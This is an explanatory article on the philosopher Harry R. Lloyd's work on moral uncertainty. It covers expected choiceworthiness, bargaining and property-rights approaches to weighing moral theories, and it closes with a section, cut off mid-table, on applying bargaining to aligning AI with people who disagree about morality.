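# Harry R. Lloyd on moral uncertainty and AI alignment

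## Harry R. Lloyd and the problem of acting under moral uncertainty

Harry R. Lloyd is a philosopher who works on moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when unsure which moral theory is true. Lloyd studied for a doctorate at Yale, and the profile on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, still lists that position. In a 2021 working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, Lloyd defends the view that nearness in time by itself strengthens certain moral duties. In a 2022 working paper hosted by the Happier Lives Institute, Lloyd considers dividing a person's resources among the moral theories they partly believe.

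Lloyd held a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, in 2023. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) describes the fellowship as paid work on conceptual problems, from January to August, for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The center's *Harry Lloyd* page lists Lloyd's interests as the intersections of machine ethics, AI safety and philosophical responses to moral uncertainty. Lloyd co-wrote a 2023 comment on language models and biological risk that recommends, among other policies, that subject-matter experts evaluate biomedical AI systems before release. In a 2024 paper, Lloyd applies the idea of bargaining between moral views to AI alignment.

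"Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining" (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, *Ergo*, 2025) develops the bargaining idea further. It lists a newer affiliation for Lloyd, the University of North Carolina, Chapel Hill. Lloyd's "Moral Uncertainty and Expected Truthlikeness" also appeared in 2025, in *Synthese*.

### Uncertainty about morality

Most theories of decision concern uncertainty about facts. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who packs waterproofs on a day when it turns out not to rain. In one sense she chose wrongly, since she carried them for nothing, but she may still have chosen well given how likely rain was and how much she dislikes getting wet. A person deciding whether to eat meat can face similar uncertainty even when she knows all the relevant facts about the farm and the animal, because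 she may still be unsure whether eating it is wrong.

Philosophers describe her state of mind with credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* defines a moral theory as a complete and consistent set of claims about the moral facts, so two utilitarians who disagree about animals hold different theories. An action's choiceworthiness according to a theory is how strong the person's moral reasons for the action are if that theory is true.

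The central concept in the debate is appropriateness. Suppose someone who thinks that animal suffering does not matter morally, but is not certain of it, is choosing between tofu, which is permissible either way, and foie gras, which is permissible only if animal suffering does not matter. Choosing the foie gras seems in some sense a mistake, even for a person who thinks it is probably permissible. Lloyd calls such a choice inappropriate. He tentatively adopts a definition from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), on which an action is appropriate if it would be rational for the decision maker if she were morally conscientious. A morally conscientious person cares about doing right, and cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than minor ones.

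### Three rules and a test case

The simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, is to do whatever is most choiceworthy according to the theory in which you have the highest credence. This can go wrong when credence is spread across many theories. Lloyd imagines a person with credence 0.01 in each of 98 theories, all of which rank option A best and option B worst, and credence 0.02 in one further theory with the opposite ranking. The rule follows that last theory and picks B, although the person is 98 per cent sure that B is the worst option. The result also depends on how one counts theories. If two of the 98 that differ only in some detail were counted as one, the favourite would lose its lead.

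My Favourite Option fixes this by adding up credence across theories and selecting the option most likely to be best, which here is A. But it ignores how much better or worse the options are. A family of examples named after the philosopher Frank Jackson shows why this matters. In Jackson's original, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reproduces, a doctor has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. The first will relieve it but not cure it completely. One of the other two is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but she cannot tell which is which. She ought to prescribe the first drug, even though it is the only one certain not to be the best.

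Lloyd's version replaces uncertainty about drugs with uncertainty about theories. The decision maker has credence 0.51 in theory T1 and 0.49 in theory T2, and the numbers in the middle columns are degrees of choiceworthiness.

| Option | T1 (credence 0.51) | T2 (credence 0.49) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | 0.2 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| C | −10 | 10 | −0.2 |

My Favourite Theory recommends A because T1 has the higher credence. My Favourite Option also recommends A, because A has a 51 per cent chance of being best and B has none. Yet choosing A means accepting a 49 per cent chance of doing something terrible to gain a single point over B, which is nearly ideal on either view.

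The last column applies the rule most widely held in the literature, maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC). This rule multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory and adds the results. A scores 0.51 × 10 plus 0.49 × −10, or 0.2, while B scores 9, so MEC selects B. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord defend MEC against both favourite rules. They argue that a decision under moral uncertainty should reflect how much is at stake according to each theory as well as how probable the theory is.

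### Comparing theories on one scale

The arithmetic in the table assumes that a point of choiceworthiness on T1 is worth the same as a point on T2. Philosophers call this an intertheoretic comparison, and MEC requires such comparisons. On Lloyd's definition, two theories are unit-comparable if, for any options A, B, C and D, it is true and meaningful to say that the difference between A and B on the first theory is some number *k* times the difference between C and D on the second.

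The best option depends on the exchange rate between the theories. If a point on T2 counts for *k* points on T1, the expected values are 5.1 − 4.9*k* for A, 4.59 + 4.41*k* for B and −5.1 + 4.9*k* for C. B has the highest expected value when *k* is between roughly 0.055 and 19.8, and the width of this range is why the cautious answer feels so secure in the example. Below the range A is best, and above it C is. The same algebra underlies the standard complaint that MEC is fanatical, because a theory with large enough stakes determines the decision however little credence one has in it.

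MEC requires an exchange rate between moral theories. Dollars measure every outcome at a casino, as Kaczmarek and colleagues point out, but moral theories share no common unit. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, considers a person torn between utilitarianism and Kantianism who could push one man in front of a train to save five. To apply MEC, this person must know whether letting the five die would be as bad, if utilitarianism is true, as killing the one would be if Kantianism is true, and neither theory provides the answer. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, goes further and argues from impossibility results that, on minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

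Comparisons between moral theories look hard to justify. One response is to normalise, which means stretching or shrinking each theory's scale to a standard size before averaging. Another is to look for a rule that needs no comparison, such as My Favourite Theory. But Gustafsson shows in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that in some sequences of choices this rule prescribes a course that is worse than the opposite course, both in expected moral value and according to every theory in which the person has any credence. The same problem affects My Favourite Option and several forms of normalisation.

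### Theories as bargaining parties

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt propose treating a person's moral theories as if they were parties to a negotiation. Each party prefers a different option, only one option can be chosen, and some options are better for all of them than failing to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt adapt the Nash bargaining solution, which is the standard answer to such situations in economic theory.

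Their model has four main ingredients. There is a set of options, which includes lotteries over options. Each theory has a choiceworthiness function *u*, and the model requires that the theory rank lotteries by their expected choiceworthiness. Each theory also has a weight *p*, the person's credence in it. Lastly there is a disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties reach no agreement, and *d* stands for its choiceworthiness on a given theory. The solution is the option *a* that maximises

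$$(u_1(a)-d_1)^{p_1}\times(u_2(a)-d_2)^{p_2}\times\dots\times(u_n(a)-d_n)^{p_n}$$

among options that leave no theory worse off than the disagreement point. Each bracket is one theory's gain from the agreement. Because the formula multiplies the gains, an option that gives some theory no gain at all scores zero, and this pulls the solution towards compromise. The credences enter as exponents, so a gain for a more credible theory counts for more. In textbook bargaining between people the exponents are equal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt need the asymmetric version because credences usually differ.

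The formula does not require intertheoretic comparisons. Multiplying all of T2's numbers by twenty raises every option's score by the same factor, 20 to the power of *p*₂, so the ranking of options does not change. Adding a constant to T2's numbers makes no difference either, since it cancels inside the bracket. A further advantage over My Favourite Theory is that splitting one theory into two identical copies, and dividing its credence between them, does not change the product.

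In the Jackson case, if the disagreement point is the worst available outcome on each theory (−10 and −10), the gains are 20 and 0 for A, 19 and 19 for B, and 0 and 20 for C. A and C score zero, B scores 19, and no lottery scores higher. The model therefore selects B, as MEC does, but without needing an exchange rate. The two differ when credence becomes lopsided. At credence 0.96 in T1, MEC switches to A, whereas the bargaining formula selects a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of A and an 80 per cent chance of B.

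Lotteries also reveal the model's main weakness, which is that it can be insensitive to stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that, with the same kind of disagreement point, if two theories rank just two options in opposite ways, the solution is a lottery in which each theory's favourite option has a probability equal to the credence in that theory. If the first theory's favourite has probability *q*, the first theory gains *q* times its stakes and the second gains (1 − *q*) times its stakes. The stakes are constants, so they drop out of the maximisation and leave *q* = *p*₁, the credence in the first theory. On this model, a person who is 51 per cent sure that pressing a button is slightly better than not pressing it, and 49 per cent sure that pressing it is a catastrophe, should press it with probability 0.51. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge a tension between avoiding comparisons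 and being sensitive to stakes, and in this case the insensitivity seems to be a serious drawback.

Then there is the disagreement point itself. When a firm and a union fail to agree, there is a fact about what follows, perhaps a strike. Nothing comparable follows when Kantianism and utilitarianism "fail to agree" in someone's head. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss several candidates:

- **Random dictator:** a lottery picks one theory, with chances equal to the credences, and that theory's favourite option goes ahead.
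- **Worst outcome for each theory:** every theory gets the lowest choiceworthiness available to it. They call this the anti-utopia point, and no single option need correspond to it.
- **Doing nothing:** the outcome if the person does not act.

The choice of disagreement point matters because a party that stands to lose little from a breakdown can hold out for more. It matters little in the Jackson case, where the random dictator point has a choiceworthiness of 0.2 on T1 and −0.2 on T2, and B is again the solution. Using inaction as the disagreement point could favour either theory, depending on what inaction would bring about. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recommend choosing whichever disagreement point makes the resulting theory satisfactory. Lloyd resists this with some reason, because plausible verdicts are weaker evidence for the theory if the disagreement point was chosen to produce them.

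The model has another difficulty, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the problem of small worlds, because its verdicts vary with how one divides a life into separate choice situations. They tentatively conclude that bargaining does worse overall than at least one version of MEC, though they do not regard the matter as clear-cut. Their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, appeared in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024.

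### Whether moral uncertainty matters at all

Everything so far rests on the assumption that a person's moral credences bear on what she ought to do. Harman calls this assumption Uncertaintism and rejects it with an argument about blame. She starts from the principle that a person is blameworthy for an act only if, given her own state of mind, she should not have done it. Suppose Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is the cure, but it is poison. She is blameless because she did what she should have done given her beliefs. If moral credences also determine what a person should do given her state of mind, then someone who is certain of a false moral view should act on it, and she too is blameless for whatever wrong she does. Harman argues that a false moral view is no excuse, and concludes that Uncertaintism must be false.

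Harman illustrates the problem with the example of Bob, a father who has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. Bob has been listening to a speaker who holds that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. He is 90 per cent sure the speaker is mistaken. If the alleged wrong is grave enough, maximising expected moral value implies that Bob should break his promise. Harman thinks he clearly should keep it, and that Sue could reasonably resent him if he did not.

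Harman's alternative, Actualism, holds that what a person should do usually depends on her beliefs about non-moral facts and on the moral theory that is actually true. Factual risk still matters, so a police officer who thinks there may be a cleaner behind the targets should not shoot, because she might kill someone. Her moral credences play no part in the explanation. If Harman is right, the problem of how to compare theories and the search for a bargaining rule both lose their practical importance. But Harman's argument depends on the claim that false moral views do not excuse wrongdoing, which she calls controversial and does not try to establish.

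Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies by changing the kind of probability involved. A person who says "there is a slight chance that this is wrong" is talking about the act, whereas a person who says "I have a slight credence that this is wrong" is reporting her own state of mind. Sepielli calls the first kind epistemic probability and holds that subjective rightness depends on it. Bob's credence in the speaker's view is 10 per cent, but Sepielli thinks the epistemic probability that women have a "proper role" which excludes driving is about zero, so Bob has neither permission nor an excuse.

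The reply defends Sepielli's own version of the view more clearly than Lloyd's, because Lloyd's theories, like MEC in its usual form, use the decision maker's credences, and Bob's 10 per cent is one of those. Sepielli's account of why anyone needs a rule for moral uncertainty applies better to Lloyd's theories. A person who wants to do what the moral reasons support, but does not know what that is, can still try her best to do it. "Do what the true theory requires" does not help her work out what her best try would be, because it leaves her as unsure as before. On this account, a rule for moral uncertainty is useful whether or not following it excuses anyone. Lloyd's definition of appropriateness fits this purpose, since a choice can be rational for a conscientious person with mistaken beliefs even if others may blame her for it. Bob's case still raises the same problem as the fanaticism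 objection, which is how much weight small credences should get.

### Permission to do less than the best

Lloyd has also criticised MEC for reasons unrelated to exchange rates. In *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, Kaczmarek and Lloyd describe a runaway trolley heading for five strangers. You can stop it only by putting your legs in its path and losing them. You are confident in commonsense morality, on which the sacrifice is admirable but optional, and you have some credence in a demanding theory on which refusing is seriously wrong. Both making the sacrifice and refusing seem appropriate.

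MEC almost never gives that answer. If the commonsense theory ranks the sacrifice as equally or more choiceworthy than refusing, the demanding theory makes the sacrifice the only appropriate option. If the commonsense theory ranks it as less choiceworthy, because of your interest in keeping your legs, the result depends on the numbers. Under MEC, you have more than one appropriate option only when options tie for the highest expected choiceworthiness, however confident you are that morality leaves you a choice.

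Kaczmarek and Lloyd trace the fault to the assumption that a single number can measure the strength of reasons. They separate a reason's requiring strength, which counts towards making an act obligatory, from its justifying strength, which counts towards making it permissible. An act is permissible if its justifying strength at least equals the requiring strength of every alternative. They illustrate this with Daniel Muñoz's theory that people hold rights against themselves, which they may waive. Your right over your own body can justify protecting your legs without obliging you to do so. In their example, refusing has requiring strength ½ and justifying strength 10, while rescuing has 5 of each. You may refuse because 10 exceeds 5, and you may also rescue because 5 exceeds ½.

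My Favourite Theory also allows such choices, since it follows the verdict of a single theory, but Kaczmarek and Lloyd regard the other objections to it as decisive. They propose instead a modified form of MEC, the Expected Balance of Reasons theory, which treats the two kinds of strength separately. They want a person's latitude to depend on her credence in theories that grant it. Someone confident in commonsense morality could then appropriately keep her legs or give them up, while someone with no credence in such permissions might have only one appropriate choice.

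## Dividing resources among moral theories

Lloyd introduces his own theory with the example of a donor who plans to give most of her earnings to charity. She has 60 per cent credence in a moral theory on which global health is by far the best cause, and 40 per cent in another on which the best cause is protecting future generations from climate change. Each theory ranks the other's cause second, and they agree on everything else. Lloyd finds it plausible that she should give 60 per cent of the money to health and 40 per cent to future generations. He calls this Proportionality. In the general form that Kaczmarek and colleagues give it, a person with *x* per cent credence in a theory should use *x* per cent of her resources as that theory recommends.

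MEC almost never gives this answer. Suppose each theory rates a dollar for its own cause as five times as good as a dollar for the other, and suppose the two scales are comparable. If the donor gives *h* per cent to health, the choiceworthiness of her giving is 5*h* + (100 − *h*), or 100 + 4*h*, on the health theory. On the future theory it is 500 − 4*h*. Weighting by credence gives

$$0.6(100+4h)+0.4(500-4h)=260+0.8h$$

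which rises with *h*, so everything should go to health. If a point on the future theory were worth more than one and a half points on the health theory, everything would go to future generations instead. MEC can recommend a split when returns diminish, but only by coincidence would the split match the credences.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargaining model comes closer. With a random dictator as the disagreement point, it allows a 60–40 split if both theories are neutral about risk. But suppose the health theory is risk averse and values a share *h* at √(h/100), while the future theory values it at 1 − *h*/100. The health theory then values a guaranteed 36 per cent of the budget as much as a 60 per cent chance of all of it, since √0.36 = 0.6. This weakens its bargaining position, so the model gives health only about half the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should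 reduce its share.

Some large donors already split their giving in roughly this way. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Open Philanthropy, which distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and allocates money to several "worldviews". But the practice might reflect a bias. Investors often spread their savings evenly over whatever funds their provider offers, so someone offered four bond funds and one stock fund ends up with four-fifths of their savings in bonds. Lloyd replies that his intuition about the donor survives reflection better than any intuition in favour of spreading bets. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are more sceptical. They suspect that in the cases where splitting seems right, either returns diminish or splitting is not better after all. They also observe that their bargaining model treats dividing the budget and tossing a weighted coin for all of it as equally good,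 a result that most people who want to split would not accept. Lloyd is not sure that this is a fault in the model.

### Property Rights Theory

Lloyd models a morally uncertain person's decision as a small economy. Each moral theory has a representative who is certain that the theory is true and prefers whatever it ranks as more choiceworthy. The representative owns a share of the person's money and time equal to the person's credence in the theory. She may use that share in any way open to the person, trade it, or make contracts with the other representatives about how they will all use their shares. An action is appropriate if it is the sum of what the representatives do after making these deals.

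This settles the disagreement point, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had left open. If the representatives make no deal, each uses her own share. In the donor case they have nothing to gain from a deal, so the money divides 60–40, and risk aversion no longer matters.

Trade is useful when different resources matter most to different theories. For example, a woman might be choosing both a career and where to donate. On one theory, the world most needs climate researchers, and on the other it most needs donations to global health. The climate theory's representative can give up its whole share of her money, including her wages from research, in exchange for some of the health representative's share of her working hours. The woman then spends more time on climate research than her credence in the climate theory alone would warrant, works the remaining hours as a software developer, and gives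 all her money to global health.

Contracts can also prevent waste. Suppose a person has 100 units of a resource to spend on goods X, Y and Z, and has equal credence in two theories. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the amounts spent, choiceworthiness is 10*x* + 9*y* − 10*z* on one theory and −10*x* + 9*y* + 10*z* on the other. Without a contract, one theory's representative spends 50 units on X and the other's spends 50 on Z, which is worth 0 on both theories. If they agree to spend all 100 units on Y, the result is worth 900 on both.

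Other contracts would also benefit both sides, so the theory needs a rule for choosing among them. Lloyd tentatively proposes Position Maximin. It considers only contracts that leave no party worse off than acting alone and that cannot be changed to make one party better off without making another worse off. A party's satisfaction with a contract is the fraction of these contracts that the party ranks no higher than that one. The rule selects the contract under which the least satisfied party is as satisfied as possible.

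| Party's ranking | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y, then Z | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Z, then Y, then X | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Y, then X, then Z | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Lowest satisfaction | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The solution is to spend everything on Y. The parties would reach the same result if each listed her favourite agreement and then gradually added her next choices until some agreement was on every list. In the contract case, the eligible agreements run from about 47 units of X to about 47 units of Z, with the rest spent on Y in each case, and spending everything on Y is the midpoint. The solution still depends on credence. If the person had 96 per cent credence in the theory that favours X, it would be about 58 units of X and 42 of Y, whereas under MEC the person would spend everything on X.

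Position Maximin uses only the order in which each party ranks the agreements. Unlike the Nash solution, it can therefore handle moral theories that do not evaluate risky options by their expected value. But its result depends on how many agreements there are. Suppose option X in the table came in three slightly different versions, which the first two parties ranked in opposite orders and the third ranked equally. The solution would then move from Y to one of the versions of X. This resembles the theory-counting problem that affects My Favourite Theory, but it comes from counting options instead of theories.

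### Contracts over time

Representatives can also trade influence over one decision for influence over another. In Lloyd's example, a person has 100 units to spend now on goods D or E, and will have another 100 to spend later on E or F. She has equal credence in two theories. Choiceworthiness is 10*d* + 2*e* + *f* on the first and *d* + 2*e* + 10*f* on the second. If each representative spends half the budget in each period, the result is worth 750 on both theories. If they agree to buy only D now and only F later, it is worth 1,100 on both. This way of dividing resources is therefore sensitive to stakes in a limited sense, because trading gives each moral theory more influence over the decisions that matter most by its own standards.

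Lloyd does not hold the theories' representatives to deals based on beliefs the person has since revised. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a second budget of 100 units will arrive, and the representatives agree in advance to spend about 75 of them on a particular good. If the budget arrives, Lloyd asks what they would have agreed if the person had known all along that it was coming, and in his example the figure falls to about 55. He treats changes in credence in the same way. What is appropriate now is what would be appropriate if the person had always had her present evidence and credences, so old bargains give nothing to a theory she has abandoned. This seems right, but it introduces an awkward fiction, because the representatives make deals on the assumption that future contracts will hold, although a change of mind can cancel them.

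The representatives' certainty can be useful when the person could learn more about morality. Suppose that before choosing among X, Y and Z, she can pay an infallible oracle to say which theory is true. Without the oracle, the contract is worth 900. With it, each representative expects to control the whole budget and achieve 1,000 minus the fee, so all of them favour paying any fee below 100. MEC gives the same limit. But on Lloyd's account, the representatives agree only because each expects the oracle to confirm her theory, and at least one of them must be wrong.

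For choices between indivisible options, Lloyd gives each theory's representative a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the person's credence in that theory. The winner decides what to do, but the representatives can make contracts before the draw. In many Jackson cases, they would all promise to choose the safe option no matter who wins. When a resource comes in many indivisible units, Lloyd proposes a separate lottery for each unit, and the result approaches a proportional division as the number of units grows.

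### The Moral Marketplace Theory

The 2025 paper by Kaczmarek and colleagues keeps the proportional shares, the contracts and the disagreement point, but replaces Position Maximin with the symmetric Nash solution, which gives every party's gain the same exponent. Credence affects the result through the shares rather than the exponents. The Nash solution chooses the option with the largest product of gains, so gains of 4 and 4 (product 16) beat gains of 2 and 6 (product 12). One of its axioms requires that removing an unchosen option not change the result, which rules out the sensitivity to extra versions of X described above.

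The new rule requires every moral theory to rank options on an interval scale, where the relative sizes of differences in choiceworthiness are meaningful, as they are for temperatures in degrees Celsius. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe this restriction as a simplification, but it makes the rule less general than the earlier theory. Lloyd had counted a similar restriction as a significant disadvantage of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model.

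Their main example of a successful contract is Procreation. Jane wants to give away her savings and has equal credence in total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is seriously wrong. One representative would fund fertility treatment and the other would fund contraception, and their efforts would cancel out. Both think that bed nets against malaria are better than nothing. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the fractions of Jane's money that go to fertility, contraception and bed nets, the Nash solution maximises

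$$(10f-10c+3m)\times(-10f+10c+3m)=9m^2-100(f-c)^2$$

The best choice is *m* = 1, so all the money goes to bed nets. If Jane instead had 60 per cent credence in total utilitarianism, its representative would have a stronger position, and the solution would give about 12 per cent to fertility and 88 per cent to bed nets.

In Trolley, no contract is possible. A runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push a man with a heavy backpack into its path, which will kill him. You have 10 per cent credence in a theory that recommends pushing him and 90 per cent in a theory that forbids it. Proportionality gives no guidance because you cannot divide the choice between the theories. With Lloyd's lottery, there is a 10 per cent chance that you should push him. Kaczmarek and colleagues say they disagree about randomising, which one of them finds plausible and another finds "wildly unattractive".

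They therefore offer a second version, in which the person takes the option that the lottery would be most likely to select after any contracts. Under this version, you leave the man alone. The two versions agree when a contract settles the choice. For example, you might be equally unsure whether a canary's life matters as much as a giraffe's, with 10 giraffes trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves every animal in it and drowns those in the other, while blocking neither saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. If canaries count equally, a fair lottery between the shafts is worth 15 giraffes on average and blocking neither is worth 18. If a canary counts for a quarter of a giraffe, the figures are 7.5 and 9, so both representatives prefer to block neither.

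The second version avoids leaving a killing to chance, but when two representatives cannot agree, it follows the theory with the higher credence, as My Favourite Option does. It would therefore imply that the person in the earlier button example should press, despite her 49 per cent credence that pressing is a catastrophe. The representative who fears the catastrophe could offer concessions on other decisions, but only if the model includes them.

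### Fanaticism and demanding theories

The marketplace approach limits the influence of a theory with very low credence but enormous stakes. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who can save a child's life or fund a group that converts people to a religion she almost entirely disbelieves. According to that religion, saving a soul is astronomically more valuable than saving a life. Under MEC, all her money can go to the religious group. In the marketplace, the religion's representative controls only a tiny share of the money, and multiplying everything at stake according to the religion by ten leaves the Nash solution unchanged. This is an advantage over MEC if fanaticism is a mistake, but MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend the view that fanaticism is correct, though hard to accept.

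A similar argument limits how much a demanding theory can require. Suppose George could buy his dream car or give the money to save a child's life. He is confident in commonsense morality, on which giving is optional, but has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must give. The Singer representative has nothing to offer the commonsense representative for her share of the money, but the commonsense representative does not mind giving it up. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that George may appropriately give all the money, or only the share that matches his credence in Singer's view.

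George has this latitude only if commonsense morality ranks the car and the donation exactly equal. If it ranks giving higher, as theories of admirable but optional sacrifice often do, the commonsense representative will give her share too, and George has to donate everything. If it ranks the car higher, giving everything becomes inappropriate. Kaczmarek and Lloyd make much the same objection to MEC in their paper on optional sacrifice. They respond by separating reasons that require from reasons that justify, but the marketplace model does not include this distinction.

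### Small worlds and complexity

The marketplace also faces Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's problem of small worlds, in which the result depends on how choices are grouped. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory and a commonsense theory. On the utilitarian theory, killing the one is slightly better and funding extinction-risk work is much better. On the commonsense theory, killing the one is much worse and helping homeless people is slightly better. If she treats the choices separately, the Nash solution is a fair coin toss for each. If she treats them as one choice, the solution is to let the two die and fund extinction-risk work, which follows each theory on the choice where it has more at stake. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt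 regard any grouping smaller than all the choices in a person's life as arbitrary, but planning a whole life is impractical.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person's options are the plans she is capable of deciding on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters together, so she should let the two die and fund extinction-risk work. Nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so such plans don't count as options. This limit is principled, but it makes what is appropriate depend on mental capacity. In the same situation, someone able to plan further ahead would have more room for trades, so a different choice could be appropriate for them.

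Lloyd's earlier theory avoids the problem by modelling the whole sequence of choices, but this makes it very hard to apply, because every possible agreement must also specify what happens in any further decisions the person expects. Lloyd answers the charge of complexity by noting that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's version of MEC also needs elaborate additions for theories without a common scale, and that the truth about appropriateness might be complicated. He suggests that a simpler decision procedure could approximate the theory in practice, but leaves developing one for future work. That is a serious gap in a theory meant for people who are unsure what to do. Kaczmarek and colleagues, in defending their version without lotteries, state that the purpose of such a theory is to recommend a concrete plan of action.

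### The analogy with factual uncertainty

Another objection is that people should handle moral uncertainty as they handle uncertainty about facts. Someone unsure which horse will win does not improve her prospects by splitting her bet in proportion to the odds. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use the analogy with factual uncertainty to support MEC, since maximising expected value is the standard approach to uncertainty about facts.

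Lloyd argues that moral uncertainty differs from factual uncertainty. He thinks uncertainty between moral theories makes outcomes incomparable, which factual uncertainty alone does not. He also appeals to the law of large numbers. Over many independent rolls of a die, maximising expected value is overwhelmingly likely to give the best total, but whether a moral theory is right does not vary independently from one choice to the next. If it is right about a certain kind of choice today, it will be right about that kind tomorrow.

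His other argument is that moral theories disagree about how to handle factual risk. Some are neutral about risk and others give extra weight to the worst outcomes. If moral uncertainty has to follow the same rule as factual uncertainty, someone unsure which rule is right for factual risk must also be unsure which is right for moral uncertainty. The same question then arises about that uncertainty, and so on without end.

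These points weaken the case for MEC more than they support Proportionality. People commonly maximise expected value even in one-off choices, where the law of large numbers does not justify doing so. Lloyd can stop the regress only if the person is certain that Lloyd's theory is the right way to handle moral uncertainty, and someone who also takes MEC seriously is not certain of that. Kaczmarek and colleagues make the weaker claim that the differences do not refute MEC but leave room for a rule that selects compromises instead of the best gamble.

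### A theory with stakes a hundred times higher

The hardest objection for Lloyd concerns theories that differ only in scale. Suppose two theories rank options identically, but one makes every difference in value between the options a hundred times larger. If a person moves her credence from the original theory to the amplified one, MEC gives the amplified theory's recommendations far more weight. Property Rights Theory changes nothing, since the representative has the same share and the same preferences. The scale invariance that protects the marketplace from fanaticism therefore also prevents it from responding to a real increase in stakes, if such an increase is possible.

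Lloyd argues that differences in choiceworthiness can be compared only within a moral theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out that people often compare them across theories, as when they say that killing animals is a much more serious wrong if animals have rights. Lloyd reads this as a claim about ratios within each theory, that killing an animal is closer in seriousness to killing a human if animals have rights than if they don't. MacAskill and his co-authors also compare two forms of utilitarianism that agree about humans but differ on whether animals count. They think saving a human life must matter equally on both. Lloyd answers that the theories do not agree about humans, since only one of them ever permits harming a human to benefit animals. One could just as well hold that human welfare matters more on the theory that counts only humans.

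His positive argument uses total and average utilitarianism. Suppose the population grows from 6 to 24 billion while average happiness halves. If a unit of total happiness matters as much on the total view as a unit of average happiness does on the average view, the change matters 12 billion times more on the total view, which seems absurd. Lloyd thinks that any other exchange rate between the two units will give implausible results in some other case, such as one in which adding a billion people lowers average happiness by 0.1 per cent.

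The second half of this argument is less convincing. A rate of 12 billion to one makes the stakes equal in the first case. At that rate, the stakes in the second case, which also starts from 6 billion people, are about 83 times higher on the total view. That is not obviously wrong, because the change brings a large gain in total happiness for a tiny loss in the average. Even if these two theories are incomparable, it does not follow that all theories are, and the amplified theory differs from the original only in scale. Lloyd concedes that he has no conclusive argument and suggests that someone might instead modify his theory to use comparisons where they exist. Côté's impossibility results, if they hold, would give him firmer support. Without them, his reply to the amplified theory depends on one side of an unresolved dispute being right.

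## Aligning AI with people who disagree about morality

So far, the bargaining parties have been moral theories that a single person is weighing. Anyone who builds an AI system that affects many people faces a similar problem, because those people disagree about morality. Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, argues that bargaining is also the right response to this disagreement.

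Lloyd begins with the harm that AI could unintentionally cause in warfare, judicial sentencing, medicine and governance. One way to prevent it is to give each system an alignment target, which is whatever its behaviour ought to conform to. There are many candidates. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites a 2018 proposal by Leike and colleagues that a system should do what its operators intend. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) says that human preferences dominate the theory and practice of alignment. The target could also be a moral theory such as deontology, on which some acts are wrong even when they have good results. *Deontology and Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that an advanced system governed by standard versions of deontology need not be especially safe, even though the theory's popularity and its principles against doing harm make it look attractive.

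Lloyd worries that a target may reflect the values of only part of society. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) give the example of a content-moderation system that must decide whether to remove a post containing the photograph known as "Napalm Girl". The picture documents the horrors of war, but it also shows a naked child, who is still alive as an adult. People who care most about protecting children may want the post removed, while those who care most about historical memory may want it kept. A system aligned with either group imposes that group's view on the other.

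Google DeepMind (2020) describes three ways to avoid such imposition. Developers could look for principles that people already share, such as human rights. They could ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Or they could combine people's differing views using a social choice rule. Lloyd's paper contributes to this third approach.

### Parliaments and averages

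Lloyd rejects two existing proposals. The first comes from voting theory and would align an AI with the verdicts of a moral parliament, a real or simulated assembly whose members represent the stakeholders' moral views. Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 for a single person who is uncertain about morality, and developed the idea with Toby Ord.

The second proposal is to maximise socially expected choiceworthiness, which extends MEC from one person to a society. The natural way to do this is to replace a person's credence in each moral view with the share of stakeholders who hold it. The AI then takes the option with the highest average choiceworthiness.

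Lloyd argues that both proposals face several important problems, chiefly that they fail to select attractive compromises when these are available. In an example of how this can happen, which is not Lloyd's own, two groups make up 60 and 40 per cent of the stakeholders and rate three options.

| Option | Larger group (60%) | Smaller group (40%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
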